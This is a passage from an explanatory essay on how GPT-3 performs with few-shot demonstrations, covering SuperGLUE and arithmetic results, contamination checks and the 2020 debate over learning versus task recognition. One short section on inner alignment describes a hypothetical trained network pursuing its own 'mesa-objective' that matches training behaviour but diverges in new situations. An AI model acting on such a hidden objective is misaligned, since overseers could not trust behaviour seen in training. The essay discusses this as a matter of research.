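The paper shows this average only as a graph, but the appendix lists plain accuracy for 41 tests. On average across those tests, the smallest model rises from about 23% zero-shot to 25% few-shot, and GPT-3 from about 42% to 57%. A few groups of tests account for much of the difference between the two models' gains. About three-fifths of GPT-3's gain comes from 15 tests of arithmetic and word puzzles, and roughly another tenth comes from WiC, where its zero-shot score is oddly zero. On the other 25 tests,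 GPT-3 gains about 7 points on average.

Larger models did not always gain more from demonstrations, measured as the difference between zero-shot and few-shot scores. On TriviaQA, demonstrations added 15.7 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for GPT-3. In translation from Romanian, they added 26 BLEU points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and fewer than 20 for GPT-3. A model can gain a lot because it uses the examples well or because it scores poorly without them. GPT-3 gained less on TriviaQA partly because its zero-shot score was already 64.3%, compared with 41.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

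Zero-shot testing can hide a difference between models, as it did on WebQuestions. When model size increased nearly fivefold, from 2.7 billion to 13 billion weights, the zero-shot score rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%, while the few-shot score rose from 24.8% to 33.5%.

### SuperGLUE and the comparison with fine-tuning

SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, allowed a more systematic comparison with fine-tuned models. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the test set with 32 demonstrations in each prompt. BERT-Large, with less than 1/500 as many weights, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. The table gives accuracy on each task, but the averages also include F1 scores for three of the tasks.

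| Task | GPT-3 zero-shot (development) | GPT-3 few-shot (development) | GPT-3 few-shot (test) | Fine-tuned BERT-Large (test) | Best fine-tuned system (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news stories) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 65.4 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 27.6 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
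| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 63.5 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| CB (entailment, three labels) | 46.4 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 0.0 | 55.3 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average | 58.2 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks. Its lead was widest on COPA and ReCoRD, at about 20 points each, but it did about as well on both without demonstrations. Demonstrations helped much more on BoolQ and CB, where they brought GPT-3 closer to BERT-Large but not ahead of it. WiC inflates the overall effect of the demonstrations, accounting for 6.9 of the 15.0 points by which the development-set average rose. The average for the other seven tasks rose from 66.6 to 75.8.

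Brown and colleagues also varied K, the number of demonstrations in each prompt. GPT-3's average on the development set was 68.9 with one demonstration and 73.2 with 32, the most that would reliably fit in the context window. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations to pass BERT-Large's overall score. But the smallest model's average fell from 54.4 with one demonstration to 50.2 with 32.

BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3's prompt contained fewer than eight. Brown and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with BERT++, a version of BERT trained on 505,000 labelled examples from two other datasets before SuperGLUE. The extra training improved BERT's score by roughly as much as GPT-3 gained when K went from one to eight. These comparisons are not quite equivalent, because GPT-3's scores in the K experiment come from the development set and BERT's from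 the test set, and because a complete test of GPT-3 used many more labelled examples than K.

Later models surpassed these scores long ago. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, already recorded systems that matched human performance on SuperGLUE.

The 17-point gap between GPT-3 and the best fine-tuned system indicates that training on examples of a task still mattered. Such training could also work with very few examples. *It's Not Just Size That Matters (2020)* tested ALBERT, a network that, like BERT, predicts missing words. It had 223 million weights, which made it nearly 800 times smaller than GPT-3. The researchers trained it on 32 labelled examples per task using PET, a method that expresses the labels as words for the network to predict. It averaged 74.1 on the SuperGLUE development set, slightly above GPT-3's 73.2 and 18 points above the GPT-3 family's 350-million-weight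 model, but well below the best system trained on the full datasets. On WiC, it scored 52.4%, no better than the 55.3% GPT-3 achieved with prompts. BERT-Large scored 69.6% on the WiC test set after training on all the available examples, which suggests that 32 were too few for either method to master the task.

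## The paper's tests for learning from the prompt

A demonstration can help a model identify a task it learned in training, which researchers now call task recognition. It can also teach the model a new rule for getting from input to output, which they call task learning. Standard benchmarks don't separate the two well, because GPT-3's training text was full of translations, quiz answers and exam questions. Brown and colleagues therefore added tasks that required calculation, used patterns unlikely to have appeared in that text, or were unusual.

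### Arithmetic

Ten arithmetic tests each used 2,000 random problems. For two-digit addition, the researchers drew both numbers from 0 to 99 and wrote each problem as a question, such as "Q: What is 98 plus 45?", followed by "A:". Other tests covered addition and subtraction with up to five digits, two-digit multiplication, and expressions with three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4*8). GPT-3 had to write exactly the right answer.

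| Test | No demonstrations | One | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three one-digit numbers | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

These percentages come from the paper's tables, though the figure for three-digit addition in its text is 80.2%. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 also solved 98.9% of two-digit subtractions, 94.2% of three-digit subtractions and 9 to 10% of the five-digit problems.

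With no demonstrations, GPT-3 answered about three-quarters of two-digit addition questions correctly when the question named the operation. One solved sum raised the score to 99.6%. A single sum can't teach addition, so it probably showed the model that a bare number should follow "A:". Readers objected in 2020 that even 50 sums are few to learn addition from. The 13-billion-weight model's results also suggest that theKEY examples weren't teaching addition. Its score rose from 15.4% with no demonstrations to 73.0% with one, but was only 55.5% with 50. If it had been learning addition from the examples, 49 more should not have made it worse.

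Format alone does not easily explain the results on longer numbers. If GPT-3 lost about a quarter of its two-digit answers without demonstrations because the format was unclear, a similar loss on four-digit addition would have lowered the score from 25.5% to about 20%, but the zero-shot score was 4.0%. Demonstrations may have helped with the calculation itself, but they also showed that long answers contain no comma, as in "10540". The paper does not break down the errors in a way that would separate these effects. Brown and colleagues wrote only that adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", seemed important for getting the sums right.

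### Memorised sums and familiar numbers

To find out whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit test problems, written with symbols or in words. They found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems, so GPT-3 can't have copied many of its three-digit answers from text in those forms. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that it was calculating rather than recalling memorised answers. This is weaker evidence, because a network that had memorised one-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. The search also left out two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems, few enough for a large network to have memorised many of them.

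A model can also depend on its training text without having seen a particular problem. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether accuracy depends on how common the numbers in a problem are. They could not do this with GPT-3, whose training text was not public, so they used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They counted how often each number occurred in its training text, then gave it 5,000 addition problems and 5,000 multiplication problems. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was at most 50. Their measure was a performance gap:

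gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A harder version of each test replaced the word for the operation with the symbol "#", so only the demonstrations showed what to do. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap, in percentage points, for the first number in the problem.

| Demonstrations | Addition | Gap | Multiplication | Gap | Addition written with "#" | Gap |
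|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 18.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

GPT-J was much better at multiplying common numbers than rare ones, although even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in its training data. Its accuracy differed by more than 20 points between problems that began with 24 and problems that began with 23. A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do about equally well on both. Razeghi and colleagues criticised the GPT-3 search because it looked for whole problems, while accuracy varied with the frequency of a single number.

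They made no causal claim, and the gap could have other causes. Round numbers such as 10 and 50, for example, are common in text and also easy to multiply by. The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, when GPT-J was given eight demonstrations. That task only requires adding a zero to the number, and GPT-J got 99.6% of the conversions right.

*Too Big to Think* (2025) found an even sharper limit in much smaller networks. A transformer trained on arithmetic solved one-digit problems it had not seen, such as 5+7, but when the range of inputs was extended to 19, its accuracy was 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. A model can therefore answer new problems correctly by filling gaps within a familiar range. GPT-3 was far larger and had trained on far more varied text, so the result does not transfer directly. But GPT-3's accuracy also fell steeply as the numbers got longer,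 which a reliable general procedure for addition would not explain.

### Unscrambling words

The word tests were a more direct attempt to test whether the model learned from the prompt. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 of the most common English words with 5 to 14 letters, distorted each one in a fixed way, and asked the model for the original. Each few-shot prompt contained 100 solved examples.

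| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or spaces inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| All but the first two and last two letters scrambled | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| All but the first and last letters scrambled | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
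| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The scores here are from the paper's main results table. The paper's text gives 66.9% for inserted symbols, which matches an appendix score from a run with different random demonstrations.

Larger models scored much higher. Given 100 examples of words with inserted symbols, the 13-billion-weight model restored 27.3% of the words, and the smallest model restored 0.11%. The researchers also plotted accuracy against the number of examples, and these plots, which they called in-context learning curves, rose more steeply for larger models. Adding an instruction to the examples also improved the scores.

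Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". Their reasons were that it could rarely do the tasks without examples and that such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in its training text, although they could not confirm the latter.

### Other explanations for the gains

Failure without examples is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-J got 1.6% of its addition problems right with no demonstrations and 88.2% with two. It must already have been able to add, since two sums are too few to learn addition from. The argument that GPT-3 learned from the prompt in the word tests therefore depends heavily on the claim that the tasks were new to it.

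The instruction was also unclear for some of the tests. All five used the same sentence, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:", even when the letters were already in the right order with symbols between them, and nothing else in the zero-shot prompt described the distortion. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) reused the tasks with a clearer, separate instruction for each, such as one to find the right word "given this cycled word". The GPT-3 paper reports no zero-shot test with instructions of that kind, so some of the gain from examples may have come from making the request clear. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the instruction describes the two anagram tests accurately and GPT-3 still restored fewer than 9% of those words without examples.

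It is also hard to know how new the tasks were to GPT-3, because word puzzles, typing errors and words with dots between their letters are all common on the web. The researchers searched the training text for each distorted word followed by its answer. In the easier anagram test, the search flagged 705 of the 10,000 items, and GPT-3 got 76.2% of these right, compared with 37.4% of the rest. But most of the matches that the researchers inspected were trivial items such as "kayak = kayak". The test scrambles only the letters between a word's first two and last two, so five-letter words stay unchanged. The search is good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the answers, but it can't rule out that the training text contained examples of unscrambling other words.

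Stored vocabulary must have helped as well, because every answer was a common English word. A model can get from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" to "succession" by finding the known word that best fits the letters, without forming a rule for deleting symbols. A test with nonsense strings would have distinguished word matching from use of the rule, but the paper does not include one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) later found a related effect in GPT-4 with rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely text, although the rule was the same.

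Reversing a word follows a simpler rule than solving an anagram, and each reversed word has only one correct answer, so this should have been an easy case if examples could teach GPT-3 any simple rule. GPT-3 still failed with 100 examples. Brown and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 handles text in tokens that often cover most of a word, so it has to recover the individual letters before it can rearrange them. Putting symbols between the letters probably splits a word into much smaller tokens, which may be one reason that test was the easiest. Tokens alone don't explain the failure on reversed words, because GPT-3 solved some anagrams in which nearly every letter had moved.

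The examples did more than clarify the format, however. Going from one example to 100 raised accuracy by almost 22 points on inserted symbols and about 16 on cycled letters, even though one example was enough to show that the answer should be a single word. In the GPT-J tests, two examples produced nearly all of the improvement when the word "plus" named the operation, but accuracy was still rising at 16 examples when "#" replaced it. Examples seem to help more gradually when they have to convey the rule as well as the format. But GPT-J could already add, so it could still have been recognizing a familiar operation from limited evidence. Razeghi and colleagues doubted that GPT-J had inferred the operation at all, and suggested that it may have been matching patterns from its training text.

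Later models became much better at this kind of task. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences almost perfectly even with all the letters within each word scrambled, while other models struggled. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) retested scrambled words and cycled letters on newer models. Larger models generally did better, but more demonstrations did not consistently help. Much of those models' ability therefore appears to come from training. By then the GPT-3 tests had been public for years, so these results are weak evidence of how new the tasks were to GPT-3.

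### Invented words and other small tests

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on invented words, whose meanings it couldn't have learned in training. They began the prompt with a definition of a "whatpu", a small, furry animal, and a sentence that used the word. They then defined another invented word and had GPT-3 write the sentence. When they defined "to do a 'farduddle'" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". They kept each definition and sentence in the prompt, so later words followed several earlier examples.

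GPT-3 wrote five sentences in this way, and the researchers judged all of them correct or at least plausible. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote that two people "screeghed at each other", which is a little awkward. The researchers generated the sentences in one sitting and did not retry or leave out any, which guards against choosing only the good results, but five sentences are too few to estimate a success rate. They had no scoring procedure and did not compare the results with those from smaller models or from a prompt without the earlier examples.

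The test shows that GPT-3 could use information that existed only in the prompt. But that information was the meaning of a word, and writing a sentence from a definition is a familiar exercise. The definitions also tied each new word to a known category. For "Gigamuru", a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a gift from an uncle that the speaker loves to play at home. That sentence would suit almost any instrument. So the test is better evidence that a model can pick up a new fact from the prompt than that it can learn a new task from it.

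In another test, demonstrations helped GPT-3 identify the kind of text the researchers wanted. When they gave it only a likely first sentence of a news article, GPT-3 often continued it as a tweet with replies. When they put three real news articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote articles in the right style, though it clearly had not learned to write news from those three. People could barely distinguish its articles from human-written ones, with an accuracy of about 52%.

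The researchers also tested the models on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with 20, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. The 13-billion-weight model gained less than one point from examples. Both models needed to know the words already, so the difference in gains may reflect how well each used the examples to identify the relevant relationship.

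### The search for copied test questions

Brown and colleagues also checked for memorisation of the standard benchmarks. Before training, they searched for any run of 13 words that a training document shared with a test question, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They deleted each match along with 200 characters around it, and removed a document completely if the deletions split it into more than ten pieces. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books, which left some overlaps in the training text.

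After training, they searched the training text again for matches with the benchmark questions, then scored GPT-3 a second time on the "clean" questions, which had no match. The length of a match depended on the benchmark. It was 8 to 13 words for ordinary tasks, 7 for the word test with inserted symbols and 2 for the other word tests. A much lower score on the clean questions than on the full benchmark would suggest that memorisation had inflated the result. In a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, but GPT-3's accuracy on its clean questions was within 0.5% of its overall accuracy.

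The table shows three of the cases that the researchers examined more closely:

| Benchmark | What the search found | How the researchers explained it |
|---|---|---|
| QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP (reading) | Matches for more than 90% of questions | The training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | Matches for 29% of questions; accuracy about 3 points lower on the rest | The copied questions may be easier, since a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop |
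| Inserted symbols | Matches for 86% of words; no effect on accuracy | The search ignored punctuation, so it produced many false matches |

The researchers acknowledged that clean questions may be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to memorisation, which weakens the comparison. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 36.5 F1 overall and 29.5 on the clean questions, which made up only 7% of the test. On QuAC, it did better on the clean questions, but there were only 38 of them. If the flagged questions were harder, that could also cancel out the gain from memorisation and leave no visible difference. The researchers thought this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no change.

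The larger problem for the question of task learning is that the method looked for copies of individual test questions. A model can know a type of question well without having seen any of the questions in the test, so finding no copies is evidence against memorised answers but not against task recognition.

### From recognising a task to learning it afresh

Brown and colleagues did not claim that every few-shot result involved learning. In their paper's first footnote, they explained that "meta-learning" described only the structure of an outer and an inner loop, and covered both learning a new task from scratch and recognising patterns seen in training. They meant "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" to be equally neutral.

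They returned to the issue when they discussed the limitations of their work. There they described a spectrum of what a model might do with demonstrations:

- recognise examples of exactly the same kind as some in its training text
- recognise a familiar task in a different format
- adapt to a particular style of a general task, such as question answering
- learn a completely new skill

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says that how far GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt, rather than recognising it from training, may vary from task to task. It says translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling words and using invented words seem "especially likely to be learned de novo", meaning from scratch. It adds that it isn't clear which skills people learn from scratch either, and that even a model that only organised and identified tasks from its training would be an advance.

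Two-digit addition belongs near the recognition end of this spectrum, given how well GPT-3 did without examples. The word tests are difficult to place at a single point. GPT-3 could have learned a vocabulary and some patterns of misspelling in training, and still have needed the prompt to determine how the letters had been rearranged. A high score on the whole task does not show how much came from training and how much from the prompt. Brown and colleagues left the question to future research, and later experimenters studied it by changing the labels in the demonstrations.

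## First readings in 2020: learning to learn or completing patterns

In the summer of 2020, readers of the GPT-3 paper disagreed about what its few-shot scores meant. Some thought that a large enough network, trained on varied enough text, had learned how to learn. Others thought that GPT-3 only used the examples to select among abilities it already had, or that it was stitching together phrases from its training text. The paper could not settle this because its footnote on "meta-learning" covered both learning and recognition. Most of the argument took place on blogs and forums within three months, and participants relied on the published scores or on small sets of prompts they typed in by hand.

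### The case for learning to learn

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave the fullest argument that GPT-3 had learned to learn. Branwen pictured a large network as many small sub-models that compete to predict the training text. Sub-models that memorise passages or use superficial cues are the simplest, so they do well early in training.

Branwen argued that memorising stops working well once the training text is large and varied enough. His example was arithmetic. A network could store tens of thousands of solved sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so a lookup table is more compact for a small dataset. The web contains far more sums, and a table of them all would be enormous, so after enough training the simplest way to predict them is to do the arithmetic. Branwen applied the same reasoning to tasks in general. Web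 text contains countless procedures that vary slightly between documents, too many to learn separately, so the simplest predictor is a more generic procedure that adapts to the document at hand. He suggested that GPT-2 was too small or had trained too briefly to reach this stage.

He proposed that attention was the mechanism, acting as "fast weights". Attention uses each prompt to compute new numbers that determine how strongly one position in the text affects another, so these numbers can function partly as weights that adapt within a single forward pass.

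Branwen's precedents came mostly from reinforcement learning. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually, while agents trained on thousands began to solve new ones. A network trained on millions of simulated variations of a robot hand learned to probe the hand and keep the results in its hidden state, much as the RL² network did with its slot machines. Branwen also quoted Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at DeepMind, who said that learning to learn is "something that just happens" in systems that have a memory and train by reinforcement on a series of related tasks.

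These cases make it plausible that varied training produces adaptation, but they do not show what GPT-3 had learned. A network could also predict varied text well by storing many tasks and becoming good at telling them apart. Even the arithmetic step is doubtful for some models, since Razeghi and colleagues later found that GPT-J multiplied common numbers much better than rare ones.

Branwen had doubted the idea that predicting text well enough requires intelligence. It had "never struck me as convincing", he wrote, because predicting text that well might take more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed his mind, although he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when such abilities would appear. He also thought that the standard benchmarks missed most of the improvement over GPT-2, so part of his case rested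 on samples of GPT-3's writing, which are harder to compare than scores.

Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, was less sure that the results needed meta-learning to explain them. In *Creating an encyclopedia from GPT-3 using Gibbs sampling*, he imagined a second GPT-3 trained on the same text in reverse order. Given a question and its answer, this model would produce a plausible prompt to go before them, including other solved examples. Someone could alternate between the two models, getting a new question and answer from one and a new prompt from the other, and gradually write out the knowledge in the training text. Cho could not see where meta-learning came into this, since both models would only be sampling one part of a text given another. He offered this as a puzzle without drawing a firm conclusion, and nobody had trained the reversed model.

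Rohin Shah, who summarized research for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI alignment, came closer to Branwen's view. The issue of 3 June 2020 had "Meta learning by GPT-3" in its title. In the summary he drafted for it, Shah said he had long heard people suggest that ordinary gradient descent on diverse enough tasks could lead to general reasoning and quick adaptation. He called GPT-3 "a powerful demonstration of this hypothesis". On this view, language is so diverse that a model must adapt to its input to predict it well, so a good language model is already a meta-learner.

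Shah found the arithmetic results most striking. With demonstrations, the six smallest models got less than 20% of two-digit additions right, the next one got more than half, and GPT-3 got all of them. The paper had also searched the training data for its test sums and found few, which Shah took as a sign that GPT-3 had really learned to add. But it could have learned this in training rather than from the prompt.

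By *Alignment Newsletter #152*, Shah was calling the practice "prompt programming", which meant designing an input so that GPT-3 performs the desired task by producing the most likely continuation. That description fits task recognition and learning equally well.

### Inner alignment

Shah also thought that GPT-3 gave some support to worries about inner alignment, the problem of making a trained network's own objective match the one used to train it. Training is a form of optimisation, because it searches for weights that lower a loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper, considered what would happen if the trained network were an optimiser too. Such a network would search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on its own objective, which the paper called a mesa-objective. This objective could produce the desired behaviour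 throughout training but quite different behaviour in a new situation.

GPT-3 seemed relevant because the trained network adapted to examples in its prompt, even though its training had no separate stage for teaching it to do so. If ordinary training can produce one process of this kind without anyone designing it, it might produce others.

Shah saw evidence that networks learn to "reason generally", but none that they learn to search for ways to achieve a mesa-objective. A network can adapt to a prompt full of French translations without pursuing any goal beyond that prompt, and it may compute its answer without searching. Adapting to a prompt is even weaker evidence of such a search if the examples only identify a familiar task.

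### The fifty-example objection

In late May, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the most detailed case against the paper. The blogger was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and did not doubt that language models were impressive, but thought the few-shot experiments were a confusing way to study them.

The arithmetic tests were the main example. If GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers, it could have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, and then it should not need examples to establish that "+" has its usual meaning. Or it could have acquired a general ability to learn formal systems, including invented ones in which "+" means something else. Examples would then matter a great deal, but nostalgebraist thought such an ability would be astonishing in a language model and doubted that the researchers meant to claim it.

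The blogger guessed that they had something else in mind, a division between "knowing how to do it" and "knowing we are doing it right now". Training teaches the model to add, and the prompt tells it that the present task is addition. In the notation of probability, the division looks like this:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | question, task)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model might be facing. The first factor is how probable each task is, given the prompt, and the second is how well the model does that task. If examples only help the model recognize the task, they change only the first factor.

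On that account, 50 examples of addition are far too many, since a single sum is usually enough to rule out subtraction. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not, unless the aim was to rule out perverse systems that agree with addition 98% of the time. Even 50 examples would not be enough for that, because such a system would have about a 36% chance of fitting 50 random problems in a row (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

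The scores for two-digit addition support the objection, since they were almost perfect after one example. Three-digit addition is harder to explain. One example should have made the operation clear, yet accuracy rose by about 15 points between one example and 50.

Shah also asked why a single example was not enough, since there are few rival ideas of addition to rule out. As a partial answer, he noted that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given score, which suggested to him that some "strength" of general reasoning increases with size. He did not know what the network was doing internally and wanted someone to find out.

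In a 2020 forum discussion, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, one participant argued that GPT-3 reasons only to the extent that a reasoned answer is a likely continuation of the text. A person asked to add two numbers assumes that the right answer is wanted, but web pages contain mistakes and jokes, so the correct sum isn't always the likely continuation. Fifty correct sums in a row are better evidence than one that the next sum will also be correct. This could be another explanation for why extra examples help after the operation is clear, but the participants did not test it.

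Some readers on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, rejected the objection. One argued that GPT-3 had worked out what addition is from the 50 examples, and that most people had needed more examples than that. But GPT-3 solved most two-digit additions without any examples. Another reasoned that because the weights were fixed, any improvement had to come from general reasoning while the model read the prompt. This overlooks that examples also help by showing the format.

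In the discussion, nostalgebraist proposed a good experiment, which was to compare GPT-3's accuracy on real arithmetic with its accuracy on "fake arithmetics". Another reader sketched a prompt for an invented operation in which 3@7=8 and 4@4=3. A model with a general ability to learn formal systems should make progress on both real and fake arithmetic. The later GPT-J test, which replaced "plus" with "#", only partly carried out this experiment because "#" still meant ordinary addition.

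### The flat curve and the largest model

nostalgebraist's second argument came from the SuperGLUE results. If GPT-3 learned as it read, each additional example should help, but its average score rose by almost 11 points with the first example and by only about 4 with the next 31. nostalgebraist called the curve after the first example "a pretty flat line" and wondered why the paper had so many graphs of model size and so few of the number of examples.

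Much of that contrast comes from WiC, where the first example only raised GPT-3's score from an odd zero to chance. On the other seven tasks, the first example added about 5 points on average and the next 31 added 4. The curve therefore flattens less sharply than it seems to, although a gain of 4 points from 31 examples is not rapid learning.

nostalgebraist at first overlooked the paper's other graph of this kind, which shows the word test with inserted symbols, and later acknowledged that it was more impressive. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues noticed that this curve was levelling off too, and asked whether few-shot performance had an upper limit somewhere around 100 examples.

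One LessWrong commenter argued that the important change came with model size, because every model except the largest had failed at several tasks. On BoolQ, few-shot scores barely moved between 2.7 billion and 13 billion weights, then jumped at 175 billion. CB and the third round of ANLI showed a similar pattern, and arithmetic improved sharply above 6.7 billion weights. The commenter compared these jumps to phase changes in physics. A larger model might therefore succeed at tasks where GPT-3 still failed, and flat scores so far would not prove that the design was unsuited to them.

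nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and saw mostly noise. For some tasks that is a fair reading. The CB development set has only 56 questions, so each one is worth 1.8 points, and a few lucky answers can look like a jump. It does not work for arithmetic. Each of those tests had 2,000 problems, and a rise from below 20% to 100% over two steps in model size cannot be chance. The commenter was therefore right that some abilities appeared only in the largest models. But this is a fact about size, and it fits both an improved ability to learn from examples and better arithmetic acquired in training.

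They also disagreed about what would count as impressive. The commenter complained that nostalgebraist had made no predictions beforehand and so could call any result unsurprising. nostalgebraist replied that a larger model should be expected to score better, and that fine-tuning was already a good way to find out what a model knew. nostalgebraist also argued that small models seemed to understand a great deal when they generated text, so their low few-shot scores might be due more to the way they were tested than to a lack of ability.

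The NeurIPS reviewers were similarly split. The first called the GPT-3 paper "seminal" and recommended it for the best paper award, mainly because one network could do so many tasks without fine-tuning. The second found the method impressive but not new, since GPT-2 had used it. The fourth was not surprised that more data, weights and computation gave better results, and saw "a lack of scientific contributions and insights". This reviewer still thought the paper worth accepting for its experiments.

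The third reviewer left open whether large transformers could reach a surprisingly high level of reasoning just by "crunching data", or whether they could not and the benchmarks needed replacing. The published scores gave little basis for deciding.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist withdrew several points. The blogger said that calling the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020 was "just wrong, even as hyperbole", because finding out what happens at a much larger scale is valuable even if nothing new appears. nostalgebraist also dropped the complaint that the model did not deserve the name GPT-3, and admitted being too confident that large transformers are basically like small ones. The largest misjudgement was about OpenAI's intentions, as nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice and was "blindsided"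 when OpenAI released a service built around prompting.

nostalgebraist still held the main criticisms: that the term "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, that newer evidence counted against it, and that the paper spent most of its effort reproducing BERT's results when it could have looked for new things GPT-3 could do.

### Marcus and Davis's story prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, were more sceptical about GPT-3 itself. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, they argued that the model learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". They compared its writing to cutting and pasting, in which it stitches together variations on text it has seen.

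They tested this with short stories that GPT-3 had to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

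OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. He used two temperature settings for nearly all of them. At 0, GPT-3 always produced the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability, while at 0.7 it sometimes produced less probable words. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports all 157 results, of which Marcus and Davis judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

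They warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, had included near-duplicates, and had tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of it. nostalgebraist pointed out that each published failure could have come with any number of unrecorded successes, and that if the game and GPT-3 had been identical, every published test would have been a failure. The pre-test may not always have used GPT-3, since according to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, the first reply in one of the game's modes came from GPT-2 at the time.

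The article also selected which outputs to print. When Summers-Stay ran the dining-table story at the other setting, the host decided to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended sensibly at temperature 0, with the butt stuck in the glass, but the article printed the other version, which went on to describe the founding of a cremation association. These failures show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how often it failed.

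nostalgebraist also objected to the scoring. In one prompt, a customer without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses, and an odd continuation suits an odd story. GPT-3 received no instruction to be realistic and no solved examples. The tests were therefore zero-shot in the strictest sense and had little bearing on whether it could learn from demonstrations.

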